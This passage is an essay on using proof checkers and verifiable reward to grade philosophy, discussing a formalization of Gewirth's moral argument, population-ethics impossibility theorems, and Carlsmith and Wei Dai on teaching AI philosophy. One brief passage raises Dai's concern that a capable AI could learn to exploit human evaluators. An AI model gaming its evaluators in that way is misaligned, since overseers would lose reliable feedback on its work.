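Someone who is 90% sure of each premise above must be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. If someone is only 5% sure of the conclusion, their doubts about the two premises must add up to at least 95%, but they can divide those doubts between the premises in any way. A program could reward a model for credences that respect this bound, but it would give full reward to both the sceptic's credences and Moore's.

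### Gewirth's proof of a moral principle

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that people act. The argument has six main steps:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
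5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same is true of every agent, so every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" is used in a very weak sense here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that even a burglar's purposes are good in this sense, because the burglar considers them worth achieving.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reconstructs the argument in Isabelle. It combines a logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. A laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second, and Nitpick found a small model showing that the axioms are consistent. The step from "I" to "every agent" needed no moral principle, although it looks suspicious in prose. The proof assumes nothing about who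 the speaker is, so it works for any speaker.

Other steps needed several premises that Gewirth never stated in the form used in the published code. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2026) documents that code line by line.

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent | Gewirth |
| Whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent | Gewirth |
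| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them | Added |
| If something possible is good for an agent *a priori* (whoever is speaking), it ought to be the case | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, following a passage in Gewirth |
| Somebody interferes with something exactly when it has no real possibility of happening | Added |
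| Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent | Added |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it. Since I need freedom and well-being for every purpose, they are good for me *a priori*. It therefore ought to be the case that I have them, which means it ought to be possible for me to have them. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them, and by the definition, I have a right to them.

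Most critics attack the move from needing something to having a right to it. R. M. Hare denied that agents who want to succeed are logically required to claim any moral rights. In the formal version, Hare would reject the premise that what is good for an agent *a priori* ought to be the case. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that rights presuppose socially established rules, so claiming one in a society without such rules would be like presenting a cheque where nobody uses money. Jan Narveson thought Gewirth might be able to justify rights against interference but not rights to help. The theorem doesn't bear on this objection, because the formal definition of a right covers only interference.

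Gewirth replied to critics that the first rights in the argument are prudential. Agents claim them to serve their own purposes, and they become moral rights only in a later step. The code can't express this distinction because it uses the same "ought" for what an agent's purposes require and for what other people owe the agent. It therefore can't test whether the argument slides from one sense of "ought" to the other.

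Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most thorough defender, sorted the objections into 66 categories in 1991 and answered each one. Two decades later, *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) still reported "widespread scepticism". Some people do change their minds. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* is by a philosophy professor who had dismissed Gewirth because of MacIntyre's criticism, then read Gewirth's book and decided, without relying on an Isabelle proof, that its core argument was right.

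### A premise that proves too much

The added premise about goodness is also stronger than it looks. Write $O(\varphi \mid \sigma)$ for "$\varphi$ ought to be the case, given $\sigma$" and $\Box^D$ for "it is true *a priori* that". The formula is

$$\Diamond\varphi \to O(\varphi \mid \Box^D\,\mathrm{Good}(a, \varphi)).$$

This seems to mean that if $\varphi$ is possible, it ought to be the case on condition that it is good for $a$ *a priori*. But in this logic, a conditional obligation exists only if its condition and what it requires can be true together. So whenever $\varphi$ is possible, there is a world where $\varphi$ is good for $a$ *a priori*. What is true *a priori* doesn't vary between worlds, so $\varphi$ is good for $a$ without qualification. The premise therefore implies that everything possible is good for everybody.

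It is possible to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is also good for everybody. The remaining steps then prove that everybody has a right to lack them. The proof also works for individuals who never act, although Gewirth meant to derive rights from agency. None of this makes the axioms inconsistent, because the logic allows conflicting obligations, so Nitpick's test could not reveal the problem. A grader that used this code would give full reward for proofs of both the right to freedom and the right to lack it.

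The repair is simple. If the condition moves in front of the arrow,

$$\Diamond\varphi \land \Box^D\,\mathrm{Good}(a, \varphi) \to O(\varphi \mid \top),$$

where $\top$ is a statement that is always true, the premise applies only to things that really are good for the agent *a priori*. Gewirth's conclusion still follows, this time only for agents, and the right to lack freedom doesn't. The premise about interference remains odd. Read literally, it implies that if an incurable illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it.

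### Principles that can't all be true

Formal work has a better record at ruling views out than at establishing them. An impossibility theorem proves that several attractive principles cannot all be true, which rules out any view that combines them. Some of the best examples come from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare.

In 1984 Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most people find this unacceptable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems about how hard the conclusion is to avoid, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a very short proof of the simplest one.

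Number the levels of welfare so that each is slightly better than the one below, with level 3 barely worth living and level 100 very happy. Write $n[w]$ for a population of $n$ people at level $w$, $\succ$ for "better than" and $\succeq$ for "at least as good as". The theorem uses two principles:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is at a higher level than everyone in the second, the first is better. So $n[3] \succ n[2]$.
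- **Quantity.** A slight drop in welfare can be made up by a large enough increase in numbers. For any $n$ and $w$, there is some $n'$ such that $n'[w-1] \succeq n[w]$.

Start with 10 billion people at level 100. By Quantity, some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, and some still larger population at level 98 is at least as good as that. After 98 such steps, we reach some number $M$ of people at level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, $M$ people at level 3 are better still. Hence

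$$M[3] \succ 10^{10}[100],$$

which is the repugnant conclusion. If the population had to double at each step, $M$ would be about $3 \times 10^{39}$.

The proof also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Others reject transitivity, or reject Quantity and say that at some point no increase in the number of people makes up for the next drop in welfare. Hardly anyone rejects Egalitarian Dominance. One can also deny the picture of welfare behind the proof. On lexical views, some goods outrank any amount of lesser goods, so no finite series of slight losses leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living.

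Because some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a theorem that doesn't require anyone to reject it. He showed that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other |
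| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number $n$, giving $n$ people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for one person's being slightly worse off |
| Non-Elitism | Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level |
| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those |
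| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones |

The proof again combines many small trades into large ones. Arrhenius shows that applying Non-Elitism many times justifies greatly lowering the welfare of a whole group of well-off people if enough badly off people gain. He extends General Non-Extreme Priority in a similar way, then shows that the extended principles contradict the other conditions. He doesn't assume that every two populations are comparable, so calling some comparisons indeterminate doesn't avoid the contradiction unless it means giving up one of the five conditions.

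The theorem lets us state exactly which condition each view violates. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare, violates Weak Quality Addition. A million people at +100 have a total of 100 million. A million people in agony at −100, together with 201 million at +1, have a total of 101 million, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher. Average utilitarianism avoids this result but violates Weak Non-Sadism. If a thousand people live at +100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding a thousand people at +1 lowers it to 50.5. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the person in agony as the better option.

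*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) restates an earlier theorem by Arrhenius as a choice between six unwelcome conclusions. One is that a population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is less happy. Presenting such results this way helps readers compare the conclusions directly.

### Which of these theorems a machine has checked

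Computers have checked several famous results of this kind, mostly about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking satisfies three modest conditions: the group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options may depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may dictate the result. Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a complete proof in Lean. The proof changes voters' rankings one at a time until the group's ranking flips, then shows that the voter who caused the flip is a dictator. Isabelle's public archive also has proofs of Arrow's theorem and of Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, a conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and giving individuals the final say over private matters.

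Population ethics has less machine-checked work. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes Parfit's repugnant conclusion in Isabelle and studies the principles that lead to it. There seems to be no published machine-checked proof of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, although the two-principle version above would be easy to formalize.

The Isabelle study also shows that formal work can reveal new options. Some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by giving up the transitivity of "better than", a step many others consider too radical. The study defines "better than" between statements in terms of "better than" between possible worlds, and suggests that changing the assumptions about worlds is a less extreme way to avoid the conclusion.

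As with Gödel's axioms, a program could grade proofs of inconsistency and countermodels, and test whether a proposed theory satisfies the conditions its author claims for it. These checks would not settle whether a total utilitarian or a critic should concede. Each can fairly cite the theorem in support of their own view, because it shows what the alternatives have to give up.

### Agreement on the formulas without agreement on the answer

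Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty even though anyone can do the calculations, which suggests that formal facts aren't enough to settle philosophical disputes. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one. On Sleeping Beauty, 28% favoured a credence of 1/3 and 19% favoured 1/2. Most of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough.

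That last group weakens the evidence. Many philosophers work on ethics or history and may never have seen the formulas, so perhaps the people who know them do agree. The earlier 2009 survey allows a rough comparison for Newcomb's problem. Among respondents who took a side, about 60% of all philosophers and about 70% of specialists in decision theory favored taking two boxes. Only around 30 specialists answered, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to selection, since people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to choose the field.

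The published arguments are better evidence than the survey. Elga and Lewis agreed on every calculation about Sleeping Beauty but disagreed about which assumptions to start from. Still, philosophers do sometimes reach agreement. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, which several serious philosophers once believed and almost none do now. Positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Critics pointed out that this principle doesn't seem to meet its own standard. That is close to the kind of inconsistency a checker could find, although some positivists replied that the principle was a recommendation.

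### Extending concepts to new cases

Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and, having no reason to distrust it, correctly believes that it is noon. The belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that it is knowledge. A program could derive from the definition that the belief is knowledge, but someone still has to decide whether to change the definition or give up the intuition that it isn't.

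Philosophers usually adjust their judgments about cases and their principles in turn until the two fit together, a result they call reflective equilibrium. Intuitions count, but a simple and attractive principle can override them, and two careful people can reach different conclusions. Carlsmith compares intuitions about ordinary cases to an AI's training data, and new cases to inputs unlike that data.

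He doubts that there is always one correct way to extend our concepts to new cases. For example, existing moral practice may not determine whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of extending that practice may lead to different verdicts. People may still want the question settled in a way they recognize as theirs. If so, teaching an AI philosophy would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics, where all rational beings might converge. This is a particular problem for verifiable reward, because Lean would accept a proof from alien axioms as readily as one from ours, so rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts would not train it to extend concepts in a human way.

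Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. One of his examples is manipulation. An AI may know that people will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it explains the question. It then can't find out what counts as manipulation simply by asking them, because its choice of explanation could itself be manipulative. A formal definition would give the AI a rule, but somebody would have to settle the hard cases to write it.

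Carlsmith's suggestions include training AIs on good human examples, having experts evaluate the results, and developing related skills such as logic and mathematics. Wei Dai, replying to Carlsmith, doubts that this is enough, because human feedback is slow and expensive, nobody has an ultimate standard to check it against, and a very capable AI could learn to exploit human evaluators. Dai also points out that philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of them must be wrong. Developers would therefore have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, errors included, and Dai finds neither option acceptable.

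The argument from disagreement is strongest on questions with a fact to be wrong about, such as whether God exists. Carlsmith can reply that some ethical disagreements may involve no error, and that asking whose philosophy an AI should follow is like asking whose values it should have. That position is consistent, but Dai's choice remains. Elsewhere, Dai sets a very high bar for a solution: an account of the right way to reflect on values that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Mathematical proof comes close to meeting that standard in mathematics, but the history of Gewirth's argument suggests that it won't in ethics.

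Another commenter questioned whether reflective equilibrium should be part of the definition of good philosophy. On a rival view, which the commenter traces to Henry Sidgwick and Peter Singer, some moral principles are credible in themselves, and intuitions about cases may be mere prejudice. A grader that rewarded agreement between principles and cases would assume that reflective equilibrium is the right standard. It would also reward too many answers, because Arrhenius's theorem leaves several ways to restore consistency, and a total utilitarian and a defender of lexical views could each reach an equilibrium. Bentham's Bulldog likewise allows that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian.

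### Does formalizing fix concepts too early?

Some philosophers object to formal work more generally, because one must first choose the concepts that a formula's symbols stand for, and this choice is often the hardest part of philosophy. A valid proof may therefore use the wrong concepts for the question.

Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, makes a distinction that supports the complaint. Let $L$ be the details of some part of the world and $H$ a small set of concepts that summarizes them. The concepts are good if, once we know $H$, learning one detail in $L$ gives us almost no further information about the others. Two trees have a lot in common, but once we know what trees are like in general, counting the leaves on one barely helps us estimate the number on the other. Ruthenis considers finding $H$ philosophical work, but not reasoning with an $H$ already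 found, however difficult the reasoning.

Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Because metals gain weight when they burn, the theory had to give phlogiston negative weight in metals and positive weight in other materials. Careful deduction could expose this difficulty, but chemists resolved it by dropping the concept of phlogiston. A checker rewards reasoning with a fixed $H$, so it would not reward that step.

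Ruthenis's account also suggests that a program could grade concepts by measuring how much the details still depend on each other once $H$ is known, and rewarding proposals that leave less dependence. This might work for trees, where we can collect data. For moral responsibility, it is unclear what the details would be, and Ruthenis acknowledges that choosing $L$ is an open problem. The approach also assumes that efficient reasoners will arrive at roughly the same concepts whatever their goals, which Carlsmith doubts for ethics.

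Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has defended formal methods for many years. He argues that vague claims are the hardest to refute, so writing precisely makes a philosopher's mistakes easier to find. He also compares much formal philosophy to model-building in science. A physicist may treat a planet as a point without believing that planets have no size. Similarly, a simple model of knowledge or belief can teach us something even if it leaves a lot out, and philosophers can replace it with a better one later. On this view, using a formula doesn't commit anyone to a final definition.

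Hannes Leitgeb, a logician and philosopher of science in Munich, goes further and argues that some philosophical progress requires mathematics. His work on belief is an example. It seems reasonable to believe anything that is at least 99% likely, and to believe anything that follows from one's beliefs taken together. But in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose. Someone who follows both rules will believe that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win.

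Leitgeb proposed that a belief must rest on a proposition $X$ whose probability stays above one half whatever one learns, as long as the new information is compatible with $X$:

$$P(X \mid Y) > \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ compatible with } X.$$

Let $X$ be "ticket 1 will lose". If we learn that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win, the probability of $X$ drops to exactly one half, so $X$ fails the test. But if the only question under consideration is whether ticket 1 will win, no such information can come up and $X$ passes. What a person believes then depends on which possibilities they distinguish. Some philosophers find this dependence unacceptable. Even so, the mathematics revealed a problem with the ordinary concept of belief and led to a proposed replacement, so it clearly didn't just preserve the ordinary concept unchanged.

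The formal version of Gewirth's argument supports both critics and defenders of formal methods. As the critics would expect, using a single "ought" settled a disputed question too early. But the premise that made everything good for everybody could be inspected because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had written it as a formula. In prose, "what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case" sounds harmless, and a reader could have argued about it for years without noticing the problem.

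Williamson's defence depends on people being free to change the formal model, as philosophers are. A language model in training usually can't change it. If the grader fixes the formulas in advance, the language model gets no reward for objecting that "ought" has two meanings. Developers could reward it for deriving a consequence that whoever wrote the axioms would reject, such as the right to lack freedom. Lean or Isabelle could check the derivation, but a person would have to confirm that the consequence was unintended.
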